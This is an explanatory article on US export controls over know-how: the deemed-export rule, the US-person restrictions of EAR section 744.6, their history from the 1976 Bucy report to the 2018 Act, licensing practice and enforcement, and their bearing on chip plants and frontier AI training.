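# Export controls on know-how: US-person restrictions and deemed exports, from Cold War laboratories to frontier AI

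## What it means to control know-how

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or information go abroad. The modern American system began in 1940, when Congress authorised the president to control exports of military equipment. It became a peacetime system in 1949, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). Most of the system concerns physical goods that customs officers can inspect.

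A smaller part of export control concerns what people know and what they do with it. The US government treats some conversations inside American laboratories as exports. It also forbids Americans to do certain work for certain foreign programmes without a licence, even when no American product changes hands. Both rules are decades old, but for most of that time few people outside universities and defence firms paid them much attention. They drew wider attention in October 2022, when officials applied the second rule to advanced Chinese chip plants, and again in June 2026, when an order cut foreign nationals off from two models made by the AI company Anthropic.

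### Goods, written technology and tacit knowledge

Chip plants use a machine called a plasma etcher to carve circuit patterns into silicon wafers with ionised gas. The etcher is a physical good that has to be shipped. Its manual is written technology, and so is the "recipe" for each production step, which lists gases, pressures, power levels and timings. An engineer can email both in a few seconds. A plant that has the machine, the manual and the recipe may still turn out wafers full of dead chips. An engineer has to look at a pattern of defects, suspect a worn part in the chamber rather than a fault in the recipe, and judge how far to move one setting without spoiling the next step. Engineers learn this at the machine, usually beside an experienced colleague. It is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that its holder cannot fully write down and that passes mainly through practice and personal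 contact.

AI training divides similarly. The goods are processors. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that American policy has concentrated on them for several years, partly because AI chips may be valuable to adversaries and their militaries. The written part includes research papers and training code. Model weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how an AI model answers, are also a file that someone can copy. The tacit part is the skill that staff use when, for example, a training run that has gone on for weeks suddenly starts to produce worse predictions, and they must decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier saved version or throw out a batch of data. They also use it to guess which results from small experiments will hold at a much larger scale. People disagree about how much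 of this skill is tacit and how much is merely unpublished.

The legal categories fit this division imperfectly. *Part 772*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's glossary to the American rules, defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or for related work such as installation and repair. The information may take any form, including speech and what a visitor can learn by looking. An engineer who explains an adjustment aloud releases technology, as does one who hands over a manual. But a skill she cannot explain is hard to describe as information.

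The same glossary comes close to describing the problem in its entry for "build-to-print technology". The term means production information that lets "an inherently capable end user", someone who already has the skill, make or repair a part from engineering drawings. The drawings must not reveal design methods or detailed manufacturing know-how, and the user must need no help from the supplier.

Export rules once defined the release of technology more broadly than they do now. *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), from COGR, an association of research universities, reproduces an older text of the rules that listed three ways of releasing technology. One was to apply abroad "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States". Read literally, that made an engineer's own experience an export. The current definition, in the Bureau of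 Industry and Security's *Part 734*, covers only inspection and oral or written exchange.

### Why a government that controls machines might control people

Britain met this difficulty in the eighteenth century. Fergusson and colleagues note that acts of 1749 and 1782 banned the export of machinery for making woollen, silk, cotton and linen goods, and that several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get round them. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 and built spinning machinery in Rhode Island largely from memory. Parliament had also made it an offence to recruit skilled artisans for work abroad, but an artisan could still leave if he kept quiet about his trade.

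The American controls of October 2022 began from a similar concern with equipment. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says they aimed to cut China off from high-end chips, the design tools and equipment needed to make them, and the components needed to build that equipment. A ban on sales does little about machines that Chinese plants have already bought, but withdrawing the engineers who keep them running might do more. The glossary defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, all of which require people to do the work.

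Another reason to control know-how is that American export law applies to American citizens who service foreign-made equipment, even when it doesn't cover the equipment. A plant that cannot buy a tool may also try to build one, and people who have built such tools before would be very valuable to it.

An old objection to export controls also applies to controls on know-how. If a buyer can get a comparable product elsewhere, the control denies the buyer nothing, and the American seller loses a sale. Since 1969 Congress has directed officials to consider this "foreign availability" when they decide what to control, according to Fergusson and colleagues. The same problem arises when a Japanese or Dutch engineer could replace an American one. People are also harder to control than machines because they can resign, emigrate or change nationality, and they go on learning.

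### The licensing system

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses, usually called "dual-use" items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS's *Part 730* explains that the EAR also cover purely civilian items and some military ones.

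BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of items it considers sensitive enough to describe in technical detail. The list has ten categories, numbered from 0 (nuclear materials) to 9 (propulsion and space vehicles), and each category has five groups, lettered A to E. Group E is technology. A classification that begins with "3E" therefore covers knowledge about electronics, and one that begins with "3B" covers the equipment for making or testing them. Items under BIS's jurisdiction that are not on the list are labeled EAR99.

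According to the National Law Review, whether an exporter needs permission usually depends on the item and its classification, the destination, the parties to the transaction and the intended use. Only a relatively small share of exports requires an application.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts destinations into country groups that determine which restrictions apply. Each group has a letter and usually a number, and BIS lists them in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. Several A groups record membership of international control arrangements. The D groups mark particular concerns, including national security (D:1), missiles (D:4) and a US arms embargo (D:5). A country can belong to several groups, and Russia belongs to all five D groups. D:5, which includes China, matters most for the chip rules. BIS draws it from the State Department's list of embargoed countries,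 so it changes with foreign policy. In February 2026, for example, BIS removed Cambodia from D:5 after the White House lifted the arms embargo, the law firm Thompson Hine reported.

A licence is BIS's authorisation for a particular export, reexport or "other regulated activity". The last category lets BIS license work as well as shipments. A licence exception is a standing permission that anyone who meets its conditions may use without applying.

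When someone applies for a license, a review policy sets the officials' starting point. Under a presumption of denial, they start from refusal, and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve. This falls short of a ban, though applicants may see little difference in practice. International guidelines on missile technology go further and prescribe a "strong presumption of denial" for the most sensitive systems (Federal Register, 2021). Under case-by-case review, officials start with no presumption either way. A policy can also presume approval, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) did for certain security-controlled items going to civil users for civil purposes in China, Russia and Venezuela.

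### Two rules, two kinds of person

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's country. The U.S. Code's *§4801. Definitions* (2019) includes such releases in its definition of "export".

The US-person rule restricts work according to who does it and for whom. *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, bars US persons from giving unlicensed "support" to listed foreign activities, including nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons and military intelligence. BIS has added work connected with advanced chip plants by a separate notice. At its broadest, support means performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist a listed activity. "Knowing"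 includes being aware of a high probability, so someone who deliberately avoids finding out is not protected.

| | Deemed-export rule | US-person rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding fact | Who receives the technology | Who does the work, and for what end |
| Regulated act | Release of controlled technology or source code | Support for a listed end use or end user |
| Place | Inside the United States | Anywhere in the world |
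| Must the technology or goods be subject to the EAR? | Yes | No |
| Role of nationality | The recipient's latest citizenship or permanent residency determines the country of export | Citizenship is one of several grounds for being a US person |

The fourth row accounts for much of what the second rule covers. An American who repairs a foreign-made machine with foreign-made parts may need a licence for the repair even if they export nothing under the EAR.

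The two rules also use different definitions, both in the EAR glossary. A foreign person is any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a "green card" holder) or a protected individual under immigration law (chiefly a refugee or someone with asylum). The term also covers foreign governments, international organisations, and companies and other bodies that are neither incorporated nor organised to do business in the United States.

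A US person, for the purposes of the second rule, is any of the following:

- a US citizen, permanent resident or protected individual, wherever that individual may be;
- a company or other legal entity organised under US law, including its foreign branches;
- any person in the United States.

The last of these has no counterpart in the definition of a foreign person, so the two terms overlap. A Chinese citizen who works in Boston as a postdoctoral researcher on a temporary visa is a foreign person. If a colleague shows her controlled details of a chipmaking tool, the colleague has made an export to China and may need a licence. The full test has more steps, and many releases do not need a licence. She is also a US person under the other rule because she is in the United States. If she advises a Chinese missile programme by video call from Boston, she needs a licence, just as a US citizen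 would. The provisions on chip plants confirm this reading, since they refer to people who qualify by presence alone as natural "U.S. persons".

When she moves back to Shanghai, she stops being a US person, because she counted as one only by being in the United States. A Chinese colleague with a green card is not a foreign person, so others in the Boston laboratory can share controlled technology with him freely. But if he moves to Shanghai, the US-person rule still applies to him as long as he keeps his permanent residency.

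The State Department controls weapons and their technical data separately, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, ITAR treats a release as an export to every country where the recipient has held citizenship or holds permanent residency. ITAR's definition of a US person, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *U.S. person* (2016), expressly excludes foreign persons, so the Boston researcher could not be both a US person and a foreign person.

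For AI, the first question is whether rules like these can stop tacit expertise from spreading. If only a small number of people know how to train the most capable models, and most of them are within American jurisdiction, then limiting whom they teach and work for could slow a rival down. The limits would achieve much less if competent engineers can learn to do the same through their own experiments or by hiring from elsewhere.

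The second question is how much the rules hinder open research, where foreign persons make up much of the workforce. BIS does not apply the EAR to published information or to the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, a guide for its researchers, advises that most university research involves no deemed export. But the protection does not cover controlled technology that a sponsor supplies for a project, and it no longer applies once a laboratory decides to keep its results private, as the companies that train the leading AI models often do.

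## Sharing technology with foreign colleagues becomes an export, 1976 to 2017

The modern argument about controlling know-how began with *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), a report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory group that thought officials were watching the wrong exports. People usually call it the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who led the work. Its four subcommittees, which studied airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and solid-state electronics, all concluded that controlling design and manufacturing know-how mattered more than anything else in keeping the American lead.

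The task force used "know-how" to mean "the detail of how to do things". It argued that an engineer who takes an American product apart rarely discovers how to make it. A country that buys a complete factory and receives long training from the seller's staff learns the current method and enough of the reasoning behind it to make improvements, and the seller cannot take that knowledge back.

The task force ranked 17 ways of passing on technology by how well they worked. Factories handed over ready to run, licences that came with extensive teaching, and joint ventures ranked highest. Trade exhibits and sales literature ranked lowest, and product sales without maintenance data were not much higher. Recipients learned more when the supplier took a more active part. The task force therefore advised officials to watch the teaching closely and stop controlling most products that had no direct military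 importance.

The ranking was based on expert judgement. The task force called it "obviously arbitrary" and did not test it against known transfers. Industry executives filled most of the subcommittee seats, and their companies stood to gain from freer product sales. But some of those companies also sold licences and technical help, which the task force proposed to restrict.

The task force expected controls to do little more than gain time. If two countries were improving the same technology in small steps, the gap would narrow despite controls, because the follower gained from its own work and from the general spread of ideas. It wanted the strictest controls for breakthroughs, which only a few people understood at first.

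The task force also worried about two newer channels: American citizens might take jobs as key consultants to factories in Communist countries, and citizens of those countries were training at advanced American institutes and laboratories. It believed that export law already covered both if the technology came from the United States, but that the people involved might not know this and the government might not find out. The US-person rule and the deemed-export rule now cover much the same two situations.

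### The universities' answer

By the early 1980s, some in Washington were proposing tighter controls on what scientists could tell Soviet colleagues. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel's report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), is known as the Corson report.

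The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology and had given some exchange visitors intelligence assignments. But it found a strong consensus that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of the loss. Its main worry about campuses, similar to Bucy's, was the know-how that a visitor gains from long participation in a research project.

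The panel opposed any restriction on university research unless the technology met four conditions. It had to be developing quickly, with a short path from basic science to application. It had to have direct military uses, or be a dual-use technology involving production techniques. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. The United States had to be the only source, or the other sources had to be friendly countries with equally secure controls.

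The panel called research a "gray area" if it met all four conditions but did not warrant classification. Its example was work on integrated circuits in which campus research feeds directly into manufacturing processes with possible military uses. For gray areas, the panel recommended that the government write research contracts that would let it bar nationals of named countries from a funded project, though not from classes or buildings, and would give the funding agency 60 days to suggest changes to a manuscript. It advised against using the EAR or ITAR for gray areas in government-funded university research, partly because universities had no practical way to monitor who learned what.

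The panel was also unimpressed by the list of critical technologies that Congress had ordered the government to compile. The list ran to about 700 pages, and some of the people who were supposed to follow it could not read all of it because part was classified.

President Reagan adopted much of the panel's approach in September 1985. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial design, development and production. The products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded work, agencies were to classify it, and to make that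 decision before awarding the grant.

This gave universities a fairly clear choice between open work and secret work. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 article in *Physics Today*, welcomed the directive as a milestone in a debate that had gone on since the Bucy report. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was more suspicious and pointed to a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The directive does allow restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export-control laws.

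The directive is still policy, according to Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, although officials have become more doubtful about open research since 2021, chiefly because of China. The fundamental research exclusion in the EAR follows the same idea but is broader in one respect, because the research need not be federally funded or done at a university. A company's research can qualify if the company intends to publish the results and has accepted no restrictions on them.

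### The 1994 rule and the dispute over birthplace

NSDD-189 did not address what should happen when a foreign colleague saw technology that was neither classified nor the result of fundamental research. Before 1994 the Commerce Department generally treated a disclosure inside the United States as an export only if the person making it knew or intended that the information would go abroad. In 1994 the department dropped that condition and began treating a disclosure to any foreign national except a permanent resident as an export to that person's home country, even if the person had no plans to leave the United States.

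The rule produced a modest number of cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* records 1,016 deemed-export cases that year, down from 1,026 the year before. The agency thought the number had probably fallen because companies working with controlled technology hired fewer foreigners in a weak economy.

In March 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general criticised the deemed export rule as too easy to get round. BIS looked at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treated an Iranian-born Canadian citizen as Canadian. The inspector general recommended considering country of birth as well. He also objected to the word "and" in the definition of "use", which lists six activities from operation to refurbishing. BIS read the definition as covering only information that dealt with all six. If "and" became "or", instructions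 for only operating a listed instrument could require a licence, and university laboratories contain many listed instruments.

BIS asked for public comment on these ideas in 2005 and received hundreds of replies. The Federation of American Scientists reported that scientists and universities said the changes would complicate or prevent ordinary dealings with foreign-born students and collaborators. BIS withdrew the proposal in 2006.

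The concern behind the birthplace test was real, since a new passport does not end family ties or a former government's ability to put pressure on someone. But birthplace is a poor measure of either. The test would have counted against a person who left Iran as a baby and a refugee who had fled its government. It would also have been oddly selective, exempting foreign-born US citizens and green-card holders because they are not foreign persons.

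When it withdrew the proposal, BIS set up a Deemed Export Advisory Committee, chaired by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin. In December 2007 the committee reported that the rule no longer suited a world in which much advanced research took place abroad. It recommended controlling fewer technologies more strictly and easing the burden on organisations with a good record. It thought officials should still consider a person's birthplace, but together with their past residence, current citizenship and conduct.

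Little of this became law. BIS created another advisory committee, on emerging technology and research, and asked for comment on the broader test of national ties, but it kept the simpler test. Its older regulation, as shown in a BIS text from before 2016, described a release as an export to the foreign national's "home country or countries", which left some doubt about people who had moved or held two passports. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, a final rule BIS issued in 2016, revised the definitions of "technology", "foreign person", "published" and related terms. Under the EAR, a release now counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, regardless of birthplace.

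### How the test works

To decide whether a colleague may see something, a compliance officer first checks whether it is "technology" (or source code) related to an item that BIS controls. Entry 3E001 on the Commerce Control List, for example, covers technology for developing or producing many listed chips and chipmaking machines. Such entries usually cover only "required" information, meaning the part responsible for the performance that put the item on the list. General knowledge of vacuum pumps does not become controlled because a listed machine contains one. BIS also kept its definition of "use" after the 2004 criticism, so teaching someone to run a listed machine is often not a release of controlled technology.

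The officer then checks whether the information falls outside the EAR. Published information does if anyone may obtain it and pass it on. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats material in open libraries, at open conferences and on public websites as published. It does the same for a manuscript that an author sends to co-authors, editors or reviewers, intending to make it public if a journal accepts it. Instruction in a university's catalogue courses and their teaching laboratories also falls outside the EAR, so a professor can teach students of any nationality how plasma etching works.

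The fundamental research exclusion covers technology that arises during research, or results from it, if the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor reviews a paper for its own confidential information or delays it briefly to protect a patent. If the researchers accept a wider restriction on publication, they lose the exclusion until that restriction ends. Controlled technology supplied by a sponsor is not covered, so a laboratory that publishes all its findings may still need a licence to show a foreign student a sponsor's manual.

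If the information is still subject to the EAR, the officer asks whether anyone will release it. Sharing it in speech or documents counts as a release. An inspection counts only if it reveals the technology, so walking past a closed machine does not. Giving someone a password can require the same permission as giving them the file, if the giver knows that a release will follow.

For export purposes, a foreign person's nationality depends on their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese citizen who later becomes a permanent resident of Canada therefore counts as Canadian, even while working in Texas. The same test applies abroad, with some exceptions, so a German company that shows American technology to a Chinese engineer in Dresden may be making a "deemed reexport" to China.

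The officer now looks up the country. Each entry on the control list gives reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism, and a chart shows which reasons require a licence for which countries. Even when a licence is required, an exception may remove the need to apply. The most useful exception for chip technology is "technology and software under restriction" (TSR). It covers many friendly countries, provided the recipient first promises in writing not to pass the technology to certain other countries.

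Since October 2022, a large exemption has also allowed certain releases of advanced computing and chipmaking technology to Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence under the new controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. Officials feared that requiring licences would damage American companies' ability to innovate, and they thought companies already had enough reason to guard their secrets. The inspector general did not object to the exemption, but he found that BIS relied on companies' internal safeguards without a programme for checking whether they worked.

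### Three people in one chip laboratory

Suppose an American university laboratory is working with an equipment company on a reactor that grows thin crystal layers for specialised chips. The company shares its unpublished design and production details with the laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. Suppose also that the details fall under 3E001, and that an older national-security control requires a licence to export them to any country except Canada.

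Three members of the group want to read the file. One is a Chinese doctoral student on a student visa, another is a researcher born in China who has a green card, and the third is a German engineer on a work visa.

| | Chinese student | Chinese-born green-card holder | German engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign person? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Country of the deemed export | China | None | Germany |
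| Does the control require a licence? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does exception TSR help? | No, China is not eligible | Not needed | Yes, with a written promise |
| What the laboratory must do | Get a licence first | Nothing further | Get the signed promise first |

The green-card holder's birthplace does not affect the answer. He still may not email the file to a friend in Shanghai, because that is an ordinary export to China. The answer for the German engineer would not change if he had been born in Beijing and had later replaced his Chinese citizenship with German citizenship.

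The rules treat all three alike in most of the laboratory's work. They can all attend the university's courses, read the published literature and discuss results that the group intends to publish. The student may spend four years learning why some batches of crystals fail. If that knowledge arises from fundamental research, the EAR do not restrict it, although it is very close to the know-how that worried both Bucy and Corson. The student still needs a licence to read the company's file.

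The student could also read the file without a licence if it concerned a different machine, one whose technology BIS controlled only under an October 2022 requirement that exempts deemed exports. The rules would then be looser for some of the most advanced chip technology than for an older reactor, because BIS's exemption lifts the newer requirements but not the older ones.

### Applications, visas and waiting times

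The university must apply to BIS to let the student see the file. Mondaq's *New Guidance For Foreign Employee Export License Applications* describes what the agency expects. The applicant supplies copies of the person's passport, visa, arrival record and work authorisation. It also submits a letter explaining the technology, its classification, where the release will take place and why the person's job requires it, along with a detailed résumé covering education, past employers, technical skills and any military service.

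The application also includes a technology control plan, the organisation's written procedures for who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. In the example, the plan might require that the file be kept on a restricted server and that some design meetings be closed, name a person responsible for access, and explain what happens when the student changes projects. Such a plan can work well for documents but is harder to apply to conversation between people who work at the same bench.

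For many foreign workers, the licensing question arises before they start work. An employer petitioning for an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled workers, must complete an export certification on Form I-129. According to Upadhyay (2026), in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, the employer declares either that no licence is needed to release controlled technology to the worker, or that one is needed and the employer will obtain it before giving access. The German engineer's employer would therefore have to consider the question at the visa stage. A student visa does not involve this form, so the Chinese student's university would not have to consider it then, although the deemed-export rule still applies to the student.

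BIS rarely refuses these applications outright. In 2020 it denied three of 482 licence applications to release controlled technology and know-how to Chinese nationals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022).

A denial rate below 1% is an incomplete measure of how strict the rule is. BIS can also return an application without action. In fiscal 2023 it returned 13% of licence applications of all kinds and denied 2%, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. The denial rate also leaves out any case in which a laboratory expects trouble and gives the work to someone else instead of applying.

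Licensing delays may matter more than refusals, especially to a student with a few years to finish a degree. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average processing time of 62 days for about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, and 60 days for 2024. The average in fiscal 2023 was 38 days. These figures combine deemed exports with shipments of goods, and applications involving China have tended to take longer. Shepardson reported for Reuters that they averaged about 77 days in fiscal 2022, compared with about 40 for all applications.

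Some companies describe much longer waits. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of American technology exporters, 56% reported that reviews took more than 180 days on average. A third reported averages between 300 and 390 days. CSIS cautions that its sample leans towards semiconductor-related exports, so the results should not be taken as representative of all licensing. They may be closer to what a chip laboratory would face.

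### Enforcement

A violation may be no more than a careless conversation, but the penalties are heavy. Upadhyay puts the civil maximum under the EAR at roughly $374,000 or more per violation, and the criminal maximum at $1 million and 20 years in prison for wilful violations. But some of the best-known cases about foreign access to technical data arose under ITAR, the State Department's separate rules for weapons. Upadhyay cites Boeing, which agreed to pay $51 million over unauthorised transfers of defence technical data to foreign persons and related violations, some of which involved ITAR-controlled information.

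The case academics remember is that of John Reece Roth, which was also an ITAR case. Roth, a plasma physicist and emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked with a small local company on an Air Force contract to develop devices that use plasma to control the flight of military drones. Two of his graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, gained access to technical data from the project. Roth and the company had at first tried to keep the Chinese student away from the restricted part by giving it to an American student, but the separation did not last. Roth also took project documents on a lecture trip to China in 2006.

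A university export-control officer had warned Roth that the work was restricted. In 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and violations of the Arms Export Control Act, and in 2009 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. On appeal, Roth argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the technology was on the government's list of controlled weapons items. The appeals court disagreed in 2011, holding that it was enough to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful.

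## Limits on Americans' work for foreign weapons and intelligence programmes, from 1991

The deemed-export rule applies when someone in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign colleague. An American who takes a job in a foreign weapons programme may share no controlled technology, working entirely with local equipment and contributing only his judgement. The Commerce Department began to regulate such help in 1991.

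President George H. W. Bush had approved the policy the previous December, four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater* (Fitzwater, 1990) announced it as the "Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative". It combined export licences for weapons-related goods with civil and criminal penalties for US citizens who knowingly helped to spread missile technology or chemical weapons. Similar penalties already applied to nuclear and biological weapons.

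In March 1991, a week after the fighting in the Gulf stopped, the White House (1991) justified the new regulations by citing Iraq's chemical weapons and Scud missiles. The regulations would cover Americans' activities when they "know or are informed" that they would be helping a missile, chemical or biological weapons programme. Either a person's own knowledge or a notice from the government still triggers the rule.

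In June 1991, the restriction on US persons was still a proposal (Bush, 1991, *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency*). American officials were urging allies to place similar curbs on their own citizens. The Commerce Department put the restriction into force that August.

For many years the rule rested largely on emergency powers. In *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Clinton (1994) declared a new national emergency and told Commerce to continue regulating Americans' involvement in activities that "could contribute" to the spread of such weapons. Congress gave the rule a permanent basis only in 2018.

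### The five listed activities

The rule is now section 744.6 of the EAR. In the current eCFR text, paragraph (b) lists five kinds of activity that US persons may not support without a licence.

| Activity | Where | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | Every country outside an exempt list | Refusal if the help would make a material contribution |
| Missiles | Countries in groups D:4 and E:2 | Same |
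| Chemical or biological weapons | Anywhere | Same |
| Whole plants that make certain ingredients of chemical weapons | Countries outside the Australia Group, whose members coordinate chemical and biological export controls | Same |
| Military intelligence | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and countries in groups E:1 and E:2 | Presumption of denial |

The E groups contain countries that the United States embargoes or accuses of supporting terrorism. The last row lists six other countries by name rather than by group, so Cambodia was still in that row in August 2026, six months after BIS had removed it from group D:5.

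For the weapons in the first three rows, the restriction covers work from design through production to repair. Until January 2021 it contained the word "use", which BIS read as narrowly here as it did for deemed exports. BIS then replaced the word with the six activities in its definition, so that any one of them was enough for the restriction to apply. BIS had declined to make much the same change for university laboratories in 2006.

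### Four forms of support

Suppose a missile plant in a D:4 country wants a German-made furnace that is not subject to the EAR. An American engineer who lives in Singapore supports a missile programme if he ships the furnace from Germany to the plant, moves it there from a warehouse in the plant's country, or helps someone else do either. These are the first three forms of support in section 744.6.

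The fourth is performing "any contract, service, or employment" that he knows may assist or benefit the programme. Repairing the furnace, financing its purchase or negotiating its price would all count. The test of knowledge is looser than the one for goods, because he needs to know only that his services may help, not that the plant will use the furnace for missiles.

The fourth form can apply when nobody ships, sends or shows anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), which added military intelligence to the list, names the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department as one of the agencies it covers. An American consultant hired to advise the Intelligence Bureau on sorting intercepted messages would need a licence even if she brought no software or documents and the bureau's staff worked only on Chinese computers.

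Officials would only need to show that the consultant did the work and knew whom it might help. They would not have to decide whether her advice was "technology" under the EAR, or whether she could have written it down. The US-person rule therefore suits tacit knowledge better than the deemed-export rule does, at least in theory. In practice, officials first have to find out that she has the job, and she doesn't pass through customs when she gives advice by video call.

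Taken literally, "may assist or benefit" would also cover an American who works as a cook at a missile plant. BIS seems to have recognised the problem. In 2024 it proposed excluding purely administrative services, but the proposal is not in force. The chip-plant restrictions do exclude administrative services, but by the regulation's terms that exclusion does not narrow the older rule.

The Commerce Department's Section 744.6 applies only where no other department already requires a licence or prohibits the activity. The Energy Department regulates much nuclear assistance, the State Department regulates help with weapons through ITAR, and the Treasury enforces sanctions. An American helping to design a foreign missile would therefore often have to apply to the State Department rather than Commerce.

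The other limit concerns open science. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) says that, under longstanding policy, the restrictions do not apply to activities involving published information, catalogue courses or fundamental research. The 2024 proposal would have written this exemption into the definition of support. The exemption would still be hard to apply to a consultant, because much of what she sells may be skill in using published methods. The restrictions clearly do not cover handing over a textbook, but they probably do cover working in a missile plant for a year applying the textbook's methods.

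### The 2018 Act and military intelligence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the president to control certain activities of US persons, wherever they are. These include work connected with the four kinds of weapons activity in the table, foreign military intelligence services, and foreign maritime nuclear projects.

The Act directs the Commerce Secretary to require licences for all of these except military intelligence, even if no one exports an item subject to the EAR. It also lets the Secretary control activities that "may support" them. For military intelligence, BIS relied on a general power to take other steps needed to carry out the Act. The maritime projects are still not in section 744.6(b), though BIS said in 2024 that it expected to propose a separate rule on them.

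BIS published its rule on military intelligence on 15 January 2021, five days before the first Trump administration ended, and it took effect in March. The rule originally covered China, Russia, Venezuela and the two E groups. Besides the Chinese bureau, it named agencies including Russia's GRU and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau, but BIS made clear that these were only examples.

The rule also broadened the restrictions on weapons work. Section 744.6 had covered services that a person knew would "directly assist" a programme, and BIS extended it to cover support more broadly. BIS also made explicit that the restrictions apply to foreign-made goods outside the EAR.

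BIS expected all these changes together to add no more than 40 licence applications a year, or about 29 hours of paperwork. That estimate is a poor guide to how many people the rule affects. Applications face a presumption of denial, so anyone who knows about the rule has good reason to turn down the job rather than apply, and anyone unaware of it won't apply either.

### The is-informed notice

Under section 744.6(b), US persons must judge for themselves whether they know that their work may help a listed programme. Under paragraph (c), BIS can instead issue an "is-informed" notice telling them that they need a licence because an activity "could involve" support for one of the listed end uses.

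BIS can send such a notice to one person or company, or address all US persons through the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give an individual notice. If the notice is oral, a signed letter must follow within two working days. A company that receives no notice must still obey the general rule.

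BIS can use the device quickly because it does not have to propose a rule, wait for comments or delay the effective date. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from those requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal rulemaking. BIS published its 2021 rule as an interim final rule on the same basis and invited comments only after it had settled the text.

The Act also exempts these decisions from ordinary judicial review, which makes a notice hard to contest. A company could still argue in court that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but not that it had acted arbitrarily, which is the usual claim against an agency. It could also apply for a licence, but it would have to stop work while it waited. Companies might never hear of individual notices sent to others, so they could not easily compare their treatment or object together.

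The power to impose a restriction without first proposing it publicly is useful when officials learn from intelligence that a harmless-looking contract will help a weapons programme. A public proposal would warn the people running the programme and give them months to finish the work. But officials can also use the power when nothing is urgent and the activity is common to a whole industry.

BIS must connect a notice to one of the listed end uses, but the wording "could involve" makes this a fairly weak constraint. BIS relied on that wording in October 2022, when it issued a notice to all US persons about advanced Chinese chip plants. It also cited section 744.6 in a 2025 statement on AI training.

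### The gap for civilian spies

The 2018 Act referred to "foreign military intelligence services", which do not include China's main civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security. If the ministry offered the consultant the same contract to advise on intercepted messages, section 744.6 would not require her to get a licence.

A Reuters investigation revealed in 2019 that the United Arab Emirates had hired more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives to hack dissidents, journalists and Americans, according to the news agency's *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies*. The operation was called Project Raven. Three of its members agreed in 2021 to pay a combined $1.68 million to resolve charges under US hacking and export-control laws, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers press Commerce to restrict Americans from aiding foreign spy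 agencies* (2026). In return, prosecutors deferred the case.

Project Raven only partly illustrates the gap. The January 2021 rule would not have covered it, since the Emirates were not on the list of countries, but prosecutors could still use other laws because the team broke into computers and because ITAR covers some services as well as weapons. Someone who only trained analysts or advised on how to organise an agency might have violated neither computer-crime law nor ITAR.

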